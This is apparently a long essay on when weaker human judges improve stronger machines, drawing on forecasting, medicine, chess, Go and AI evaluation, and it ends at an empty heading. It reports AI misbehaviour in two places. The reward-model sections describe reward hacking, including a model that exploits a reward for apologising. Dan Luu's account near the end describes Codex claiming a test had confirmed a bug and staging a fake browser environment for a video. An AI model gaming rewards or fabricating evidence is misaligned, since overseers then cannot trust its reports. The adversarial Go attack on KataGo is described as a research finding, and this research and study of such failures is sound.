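Weather forecasting has one of the longest public records of people adjusting a machine's numbers. The US Weather Prediction Center publishes scores for its rainfall forecasts going back to 1961, and compares them with those of computer models for the years 1993 to 2024. Its main measure is the threat score, which counts places where the forecast and the actual rain both passed a given amount:

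threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Over roughly two decades to the early 2010s, the centre's forecasters scored 20 to 40 per cent higher than the two main US models at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall in the coming day. If a model scored 0.25, the forecasters would have scored 0.30 to 0.35. Their margin over the leading European model was only 5 to 15 per cent, but still too large to be chance. Forecasters also beat the standard automated guidance for maximum temperatures several days ahead, and their improvements tended to be largest when they changed it by 8°F or more.

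No forecaster working by hand could match these models, so weaker judges seem to have improved stronger machines for decades. They succeeded partly because they knew how the models failed. One US model tended to produce small areas of absurdly heavy rain, which a forecaster could recognise and delete. Models were also poor at predicting where thunderstorms would occur. New versions removed some of these faults but introduced others, so forecasters still had errors to correct as the models improved.

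The forecasters also had the advantage of seeing several models at once. By the formula above, anyone who sensibly averages models with partly independent errors should beat each of them, and software can do this too. The forecasters did not beat the best automated product, which blended many model runs and corrected their usual biases. Much of their margin over single models therefore probably came from work that a program could do. These comparisons predate the machine-learned weather models that forecasting centres began to run in the mid-2020s.

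### Overriding a decision

Averaging a person's judgment with a machine's, with a small weight on the person's, works for quantities such as rainfall but not for all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to abandon a landing. In those cases, the person has to either accept the machine's choice or replace it.

Let e be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong. The person corrects a share s of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct decisions. On average, the person removes es errors per decision and adds (1 − e)f new ones, and so helps only if

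s/f > (1 − e)/e

To improve on a machine that errs 10 per cent of the time, a person must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. If the machine errs 1 per cent of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely to do so. The chess player in the earlier hypothetical test overrode two of the engine's ten errors and 12 of its 90 correct moves, and so was 1.5 times as likely to override an error as a correct move.

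A person with the same skill can improve a weaker machine's results and worsen a stronger one's. Suppose someone catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of correct decisions, a ratio of 20. With a machine that errs 10 per cent of the time, this person raises accuracy from 90 to 92.2 per cent. With one that errs 1 per cent of the time, the person lowers it from 99 to about 97.4 per cent. Ciancarini and Pareschi call someone in the second situation an "asymmetric error channel", with far more correct choices to spoil than errors to repair, but add that the person may still be useful in setting objectives or choosing the tools.

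Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a machine error that nobody corrects costs C, and a wrong override costs D, the condition becomes

s/f > (1 − e)/e × D/C

Abandoning a landing that would have been fine wastes some fuel and a few minutes, while continuing a bad one can destroy the aircraft. If the second mistake is 20 times as harmful as the first, the likelihood ratio needed to justify overriding the machine at a 1 per cent error rate falls from 99 to about 5. Airlines are therefore right to let pilots break off an approach on fairly weak evidence. The ratio does not fall in the same way for collision-avoidance instructions, because wrongly overriding one can cause a collision. This supports the rule that pilots must obey them.

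### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. Even if the observer is generally worse than the formula at predicting cinema visits, the observer should overrule it, because the broken leg is decisive and the formula does not include it. The view from the cabin window on Qantas 32 was information of this kind.

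A weaker judge can help only if broken legs exist and people find real exceptions more often than they invent them. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state this second condition, which is the override inequality in other symbols, in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the machine is more accurate than the person and the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. Meehl doubted that people met this condition. In a 1989 review, he and two colleagues concluded that clinicians free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions and spoiled more of its conclusions than they corrected.

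A fact that only the human knows, such as a broken leg, also stops being an advantage once somebody enters it into the machine. An observer who keeps finding the same kind of exception can usually describe it to a programmer. The advantage lasts longer where the exceptions keep changing, or where nobody has a practical way to record what the person can see.

### Doctors, birds and hotel reviews

Campagner and colleagues also published counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then decided. We can use these counts to calculate s/f for each study and compare it with the ratio the doctors needed to beat the AI.

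| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | s/f | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
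| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

In the last three studies, doctors using AI did better than either the AI or the doctors alone, but in each study the unaided doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the four studies where the AI was stronger, doctors using it did worse than the AI alone. So in none of the seven did weaker doctors improve a stronger AI, although the study of small-bowel lesions came close. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and the X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images.

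In the four failures taken together, doctors lost far more by rejecting good advice from the AI than by accepting bad advice. They stuck to a wrong first answer 66 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but gave up a right one only 14 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it, but the counts suggest a different explanation.

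Experiments outside medicine show the same split. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. A weaker judge often improved a stronger one in these experiments, but in most of those cases the weaker judge was the machine.

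One research team ran two of the tasks, with the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, matching its score required users in each to correct its wrong answers at about 2.7 times the rate at which they overrode its right ones. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors to reach 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which would mean that the people who most need its help are the least able to correct it.

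The person and the AI judged the same review or photograph, so the person had no information that the AI lacked. The results are therefore limited evidence about jobs in which people do have such information. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so the average mainly describes this arrangement. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would each do. Their average was positive but could easily have been due to chance.

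In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, human-AI combinations did better relative to the stronger partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers tested so many characteristics that some would pass that threshold by luck. The finding that combinations did worse on average than the stronger partner is more secure, although the gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 standard deviations when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments.

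### Simulated centaurs

Experiments with people rarely show how much a team could gain from a perfect judge choosing between the human and the machine. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, estimated this by building chess teams entirely from software. Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to play like a strong club player rated 1900, stood in for the human. Its partner was a network from Leela, the engine that learned by playing itself, and neither network looked ahead. When the two proposed the same move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a manager chose between them. Using a separate manager made it possible to study the skill of choosing which partner to trust apart from that of finding moves.

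In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, playing both sides of 500 opening positions.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

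The expert manager was a stronger version of Stockfish, which scored both proposed moves and picked the one with the higher score. Letting it search much deeper added little. At its greatest depth, the expert would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves, but as a manager it never scored above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the expert evaluating each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It could choose a move that was excellent only with an exact follow-up ten moves later, which neither Maia nor Leela would find.

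The trained manager received the position but not the two proposed moves. Whenever the two partners disagreed in a practice game, the researchers played out both moves to the end of the game, with the current manager making the remaining choices, and then trained the next manager on which move had done better. By the Elo formula, the team's score of 0.5435 put it about 100 points above Maia alone. Knowledge of the two partners helped more than knowledge of chess, which fits the freestyle winners' close study of how each engine behaved.

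The trained manager's knowledge was hard to put into words. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using familiar chess features such as material, pawn structure and the freedom of the king. No single feature made much difference. A large network that combined them all still scored 0.47, but a simple weighted sum chose the same partner every time. A rule of thumb such as trusting the human in quiet positions would probably have failed too.

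The oracle played out the game after each proposed move, using the actual opponent's replies, and then picked the move that had turned out better. No real player could do this, because it requires knowing exactly how the opponent will respond. The oracle's score corresponds to a gain of about 310 Elo points over Maia. Some of that gain must have come from exploiting one particular opponent, and an oracle choosing between two different engines would gain as well. The score therefore measures how much the choice between two suggestions mattered, and only partly the value of the human-like ones.

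The researchers then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three increasingly strong Leela networks, raising the opponent's strength to match. With the smallest gap between Maia and Leela, teams managed by the expert or the trained manager outperformed Leela playing alone, and the expert did better. With the larger gaps, neither manager's team outperformed Leela. The oracle still improved every team considerably, though it rarely chose Maia's moves. Some of Maia's human-like moves were therefore useful even when Leela was far stronger, but they were rare, and neither the expert nor the trained manager could pick them out from the many that would have made things worse.

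This result partly reconciles the two sides of the centaur dispute. A player like Edwards can be right that people still see things engines miss, but a team may do best by ignoring the person, because nobody can tell in time which suggestions are good. The experiment is limited as evidence about people, because Maia predicts human moves correctly only a little over half the time. It also cannot explain an idea, test it on an engine or decide that a position deserves another hour, all of which real centaurs did.

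### A flaw that amateurs could exploit

In chess, a person who hopes to correct an engine has to find rare errors scattered over many kinds of position. Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Go programs have been stronger than the best professionals since the late 2010s, but researchers found a single large error that people could learn to recognise.

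Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their attacker needed about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won more than 97 per cent of games against it at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of 50 test games.

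The attacker otherwise played poorly. *Human games*, the project's record of games involving people, shows that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it comfortably. Another team member, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts Pelrine one level below the top amateur rank. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

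An average rating is thus a poor guide to where a player makes errors. KataGo was far stronger than Pelrine overall but far weaker at judging rings of stones. A person who knew this and overrode KataGo only when a ring was in danger would easily pass the override test, because the warning sign is plain and the person would leave every other move alone. Programming KataGo to request help when its confidence was low would not have worked, because its estimated chance of winning was close to 100%.

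KataGo's developer began the first repair in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences.

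| Defence | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| More than a year of training on ring positions | The attacker won 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | The final attacker won 42% of games |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | The attacker won 78% of games |

KataGo and the other defenders examined 65,536 positions per move in these games, far more than they needed to play at a high level. The defences made attacks take more resources, and the two defenders that trained on attacks held up well against those attacks. But neither could generalise from them to the next variation, although Tseng and colleagues judged that a person would find the variations about equally easy to handle. The vision transformer trained only by playing itself, and it occasionally lost even to the original attacker. A human expert could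 still carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

The Go results are the best evidence that a much weaker judge can sometimes see what a much stronger machine misses. They are weaker evidence that people can find such gaps unaided. Go players had sparred with KataGo and used it to analyse their games for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before another program found it. Once people can describe a warning sign as simple as a ring of stones, they can also write a program to watch for it. A person's knowledge of the flaw is therefore most valuable after it is discovered and before someone builds a reliable check.

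## Whether success can be measured without asking people

Success in these fields can be measured by outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Checkmate decides who won a game of chess, and safe arrival and profit do much the same for flying and trading. In Go, the capture of a ring of stones showed that KataGo had misjudged it. Such outside criteria let researchers show that a machine judges better than people. They also let developers train the machine without human verdicts, as DeepMind did when AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. The test for a useful override needs an outside criterion too, because counting the wrong decisions a person corrected requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

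Experimental science also has an external measure of success. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran them and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The results did not depend on what any biologist thought, but an experiment cannot show whether its question was worth answering. King notes that people usually define the problem a predictive model works on and supply its measure of success. He thinks they are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable.

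### Two kinds of verdict

When engineers call an aircraft design safe, their verdict is evidence about whether it is safe. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond within about four seconds, and this would have been just as wrong if every engineer in the company had agreed with it.

If a patient refuses an operation, no doctor can discover that the patient was really consenting all along. The patient's verdict is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what determines whether they consent. Verdicts about what someone enjoys or what a town wants to do with an empty site are also partly constitutive, though people can be confused about their own tastes, and a town's decision depends on rules about who may vote.

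Many decisions combine a question of fact with a choice that depends on what someone wants. For example, a machine can take over estimating a patient's chance of recovery from an operation and still leave the patient to decide whether to accept an 80 per cent chance.

A question can lack an outside criterion without being constitutive. Nobody can check today whether a new reactor will run safely for 60 years, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Experts' opinions substitute for a test that would be too slow or dangerous, and a better way of predicting the result could replace them.

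Having the final say does not make a verdict correct by definition either. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with the example of a scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is applying a rule and can apply it wrongly. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, people would be playing a different game. Wimbledon could replace its line judges with cameras in 2025 because the judges' calls had always been about where the ball landed.

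### Predicting a verdict and giving it

The case for a lasting human role rests on constitutive verdicts, where the answer depends on what people decide. A machine can't find the answer before they have decided, because there isn't one yet. For example, a patient has just as much to consent to however good machines become. This argument applies only to the verdict itself, so machines could still do all the work that leads up to it, such as drawing up the options and forecasting their effects.

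A critic can reply that people often give verdicts without enough thought. A patient who signs a form after three minutes might have refused after a night to consider it. If the considered verdict is the one that matters, it is a fact about the patient, and a machine with access to the patient's history might be a better guide to it than the hurried signature.

Medicine faces a version of this problem when patients cannot speak for themselves. Relatives often decide for them, but a 2006 review led by David Shalowitz found that relatives predicted the patient's choice correctly only about 68 per cent of the time. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's choice from those of similar patients. If the tool proved more accurate than relatives, doctors would have a good reason to consult it, because they cannot ask an unconscious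 patient.

When a patient can answer, predicting their answer does not give anyone the authority to decide for them, just as a perfectly accurate opinion poll does not elect anyone. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that where no independent standard of a fair outcome exists, people have to carry out the fair procedure, because only that makes the result fair. In such cases, a machine's prediction cannot replace the procedure, even if it is correct.

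Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, makes a similar point about decisions that must preserve human judgment, among other things. One of his examples is a senior doctor discussing irreversible options with a cancer patient. He proposes a way to classify decisions but gives no evidence that patients do better under it.

The critic's point about haste is still good, but it supports using the machine differently. If a program predicts that a patient will regret signing, the hospital can show the patient the prediction and suggest waiting a day. The patient then makes a better judgment that is still their own.

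The argument from authority is weaker for small matters of taste, where people lose little by letting a program choose the next song. People can also hand over larger decisions, as when they appoint a proxy. They keep the power to delegate the decision and to take it back, but using that power may require far less judgment than making the decision. Authority also doesn't guarantee influence. Jadad warns that a machine may frame the problem and narrow the options before a named person approves the decision. The Citigroup trader had full authority over 646 soft warnings and dismissed them all at once.

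### What stayed open in chess, flying and trading

Checkmate determines who won a game, but people have to decide how much a draw is worth. Most tournaments give half a point. Norway Chess gives three points for a win and one for a draw, with an extra half-point for winning a fast tie-break game. The editor of The Week in Chess doubted he would ever grow to like this system. Suppose one player wins four games, draws one and loses five, while another draws all ten. Under the usual scoring, the second player leads by 5 to 4½. Under Norway Chess scoring, before any tie-break points, the first leads by 13 to 10. An engine can compute both totals, but the games don't determine which scoring system to use.

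Chess officials keep revising how results are scored. Since March 2026, the tie-break rules of the international chess federation, FIDE (2026), have allowed organisers who use another scoring system to calculate results on the traditional scale as well. In *How many points should you get for a draw?*, Nickel recalls his 2015 proposal that correspondence chess give three-quarters of a point for some draws, such as stalemating the opponent. Rutar's trial is a more ambitious attempt of the same kind.

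The ICCF rules include an optional tie-break that rewards players for predicting their opponent's moves. The organiser chooses a range of moves during which players submit a guess at the opponent's next move along with their own move, and they score a point for each correct guess. If the game is drawn, the player with more points gets the tie-break credit, and Black gets it if they are level.

The same rules settle some games by calculation and others by agreement. With seven or fewer pieces left, a win in the exact tables counts even where the 50-move rule would otherwise allow a draw. Software finds the result, but officials decided that it should override the older rule. If a game is unfinished when the tournament ends and both players claim a draw, the server records a draw without anyone examining the position, even if one player was winning.

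In flying, whether flights arrive safely does not determine how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. During the US government shutdown of November 2025, air traffic controllers worked without pay and staff shortages grew. The FAA (2025) announced a temporary 10 per cent cut in flights at 40 busy airports, after a weekend with 2,740 delays. The agency planned to phase in the cut, but an FAA order (2025) held it at 6 per cent. According to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order*, the agency then reduced the cut to 3 per cent and later ended it as staffing recovered.

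The effect of tired controllers on collision risk is a factual question, and a good model might have estimated it better than the officials did. But the model could not have shown that 6 per cent was the right cut without a value for a cancelled journey compared with a small increase in the risk of an accident. Airlines make a similar choice when they set a crosswind limit for landing, since a stricter limit means more diversions.

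They also have to put a price on time. As Roberson (2007), in *Fuel Conservation Strategies*, explains, the cost index that crews enter into the flight computer is

cost index = cost of time ($ per hour) / cost of fuel (cents per pound)

An airline that values an hour of flight time at $1,500 and pays 50 cents a pound for fuel gets a cost index of 30. If it values the hour at $3,000, the index is 60 and the aircraft flies faster. Software can look up crew pay, but part of the cost of time depends on how much the airline minds keeping passengers waiting. Fuel makes up nearly a third of airlines' operating costs, according to Jeppesen (2026), so choosing an aircraft's speed is now a financial decision as well as a technical one.

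Likewise, profit does not determine which trades should stand after a market breaks down. Exchanges now have numerical rules for cancelling trades, but under the Texas Stock Exchange's rules (TXSE, 2026), an officer may in some cases replace the reference price used in the calculation.

Chess officials, regulators and exchange officers would still have to make some choices themselves, however good engines, autopilots and trading programs became. A few people can make these choices for thousands of players, pilots and traders, so this is a much stronger argument for keeping human authority than for keeping jobs.

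### Checking proofs and checking what they prove

Mathematicians used to accept a proof once experts had read it and found no mistake. The experts' approval was evidence that the proof was correct but never guaranteed it, and sometimes the evidence was weak. After Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, referees spent years checking it and reported that they were only 99 per cent certain it was correct.

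Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which spells out every step so that software can check it against the rules of logic. The work took about 20 work-years and produced 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof-checking program most popular with mathematicians. The formalisation took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. In November, Lean also confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI, according to Naru News' *What is a formal proof*.

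Whether each step follows from the previous ones can be determined without relying on human judgment, so software could take over almost all of the checking, and no referee has to read 13 million lines, which would be impossible anyway. But software cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for counting numbers, which includes zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that is accidentally too easy can have a valid proof.

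A Lean expert would spot the zero at once, but other statements are far longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines, which AI wrote, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all those that matter. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the software proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

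OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code confirms only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had confirmed the proof of the conjecture.

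A written proof can also differ from its formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not match the proof in the text. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the text contains mistakes, but someone who reads the text to learn why the theorem is true may learn something false.

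Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The result concerns all possible texts, and it gives no reason to think that people would do better. For a famous theorem, an AI could probably compare the code with a century of textbooks more thoroughly than any mathematician could. For a new conjecture, the person who proposed it may have to say what it was supposed to mean, and their answer partly determines what it means.

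Some mathematicians want more than a correct answer. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. A Lean check can give him good reason to believe a theorem without giving him an understanding of its proof.

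### How well AI judges agree with people

A proof checker such as Lean can't grade a legal opinion or a consoling message. Developers who want to grade thousands of these often use an AI judge, a language model with instructions on how to score another model's answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that in an influential early study, strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80 per cent of the time.

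AI judges do well when the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each judged 30 responses on whether they broke a given rule. The AI judge agreed with the people 86.7 per cent of the time, and the people agreed with one another 88.9 per cent of the time.

In some studies the judge does better than that. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked 50 people with graduate training to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. The AI judge agreed with their individual verdicts 68 per cent of the time, which is more often than two of the experts typically agreed with each other. It also matched the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs. This directly supports the critic who thinks machines can predict a group's verdict better than one of its members can, although ten pairs are too few to say by how much.

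Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that each person's score combines a view everyone shares with a personal part unrelated to anyone else's, and that two people's scores have a correlation of r. A machine that captured the shared view perfectly, and nothing else, would correlate with each person at

√r

which is larger than r whenever r lies between 0 and 1. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated business advice, and the average correlation between two of them was only 0.158. The machine in this example would reach about 0.40. But one of the experts would also correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen, and that is the fairer figure for an AI judge to beat when researchers compare it with a group average. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which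 compared AI judges with the average of two experts on emotional support, warns against reading such results as a victory over the experts.

Averaging away personal differences in judgment usually helps when evidence can settle a question, because most of those differences are error, but on a question of taste they may be what the researchers wanted to know. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on executives' decisions, found that its AI judge correlated with people better than they did with each other, partly because it exaggerated the gap between the best and worst models. The AI judge also failed to capture the variety in the human opinions.

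AI judges can also err in the other direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a human committee grading a Polish legal exam scored a strong model 29 points above a weak one, while the AI judge's scores for the best and worst models differed by only five points. The AI judge scored every paper higher than the committee did and gave too much credit for legal citations and logical flow.

Medical studies have found similar problems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with specialists about which system was best but not about how to rank the rest. The two judges that agreed more closely with the specialists had average correlations of 0.467 and 0.267 with them, and a panel of several models had −0.067.

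*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four judges on 50 answers to questions that left out something a doctor would need to know. Of two independent clinicians, one accepted 52 per cent of the answers and the other 70 per cent. The judges accepted between 14 and 32 percentage points more than the stricter clinician, so the strictest judge was within the human range and the most lenient was well above it. Adding more judges did not bring the result closer to the clinicians' verdicts, which is what one would expect if the judges were all lenient in the same way.

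### Training against a stand-in for approval

An AI judge whose ratings closely match people's on ordinary answers may stop matching them once developers train another system to get high ratings from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

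*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why measuring success without asking people can fail. The reward model learned to score answers from the ones that people compared, but training pushes the language model toward answers that were rare or absent among them, and nobody knows whether the scores for those answers still match human opinion. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which a language model can exploit by apologising.

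*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small numerical example in which a system can give three answers, and the reward model's score is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent some irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
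| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks useful, because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But C, the worst answer, has the highest score. Now suppose that the system generates n answers each time and keeps the one with the highest score. The average acceptability of what it keeps is

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

This is 0.74 with a single answer and rises to 0.84 with four, because the system usually has an A to choose over B. It falls to 0.58 with 50 answers and 0.47 with 100, because C has almost certainly turned up by then. The score keeps rising throughout, so developers who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

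Experiments with real language models have produced the same curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who used one fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against the imitations, the score from the original model first rose and then fell. When the system simply kept the best of n answers, the original model's score followed

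R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection had moved the system's answers from where they started, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. Because the "human raters" were a model too, the experiment shows how imitations fail but not how soon they would fail with people.

Researchers can catch the problem when they have a measure of success that doesn't depend on human judgment. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots against reward models that scored images of their work, and compared those scores with the simulator's record of success. The only comparable check for consoling messages or town plans is to ask people again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less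 than the last.

Even someone who does not care about authority has a reason to keep asking for human verdicts. A program might predict a town's considered wishes very accurately across ordinary proposals. But if a second program searches millions of plans for the one with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to find plans that the first program has overrated. A vote by the residents would be the best way to find out whether a plan was overrated.

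## What work with current AI systems shows

Studies of current AI systems usually compare people with and without the machine but do not measure the machine alone. They can therefore test whether the machine helps people (augmentation), but not whether the two together outperform either alone (synergy). Chess research has a similar gap. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 recent lines of research in the field and found that collaboration between people and AI was among the less explored topics.

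### People checking code they did not write

In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

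METR also gave a small set of these tasks to an AI agent, a system that carries out a job in many steps with tools such as a code editor. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a person's review, according to a progress report by METR (2025). In a rough comparison of the two exercises, developers in early 2025 worked faster alone than with AI, and the agent alone rarely produced acceptable work.

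A little arithmetic explains how a useful tool can slow people down. Let t be the time a developer needs to do a task by hand, p the chance that the AI does it acceptably, and c the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. If the developer redoes the failures by hand, the expected time with AI is

c + (1 − p)t

which is shorter than t only if

p > c/t

If a three-hour task takes 15 minutes of instructing and checking, it is worth delegating as long as the AI succeeds more than 8 per cent of the time. If the instructing and checking take two hours, the AI has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. METR's developers knew their projects well, which kept down the time they needed to do the tasks themselves.

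The models soon improved. METR estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate was three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When METR tried to repeat its trial, some developers did not want to do the tasks assigned to the group without AI. The developers most keen on AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data, which makes it harder to measure how well people work without it.

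There is less evidence on how carefully people check AI-written code. In January 2026 the company Sonar published a survey of more than 1,100 developers, who estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42 per cent of the code they committed. Nearly all said they did not fully trust such code, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the result. Developers may also overstate how careful they are, so the real share may be lower.

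At AI companies, the amount of work to check has grown very quickly. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent eight hours a day checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent running time, and one who spent two hours would have less than three minutes. Running time is an imperfect measure, since an agent waiting for a test to finish produces nothing to read. But nobody could follow that much work step by step, as a pilot follows an autopilot.

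In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese published one of the few studies comparing code review by people, by a model, and by the two together. They trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who used the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. People therefore still improved the review, mainly by rejecting false alarms. They would have less to reject if a newer model raised fewer of them, and the study is too old to show whether people would still help.

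A person's check of an agent's work is most useful when it does not rely on evidence the agent supplied. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to make the video. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu thought the agent had still saved him a lot of time.

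### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

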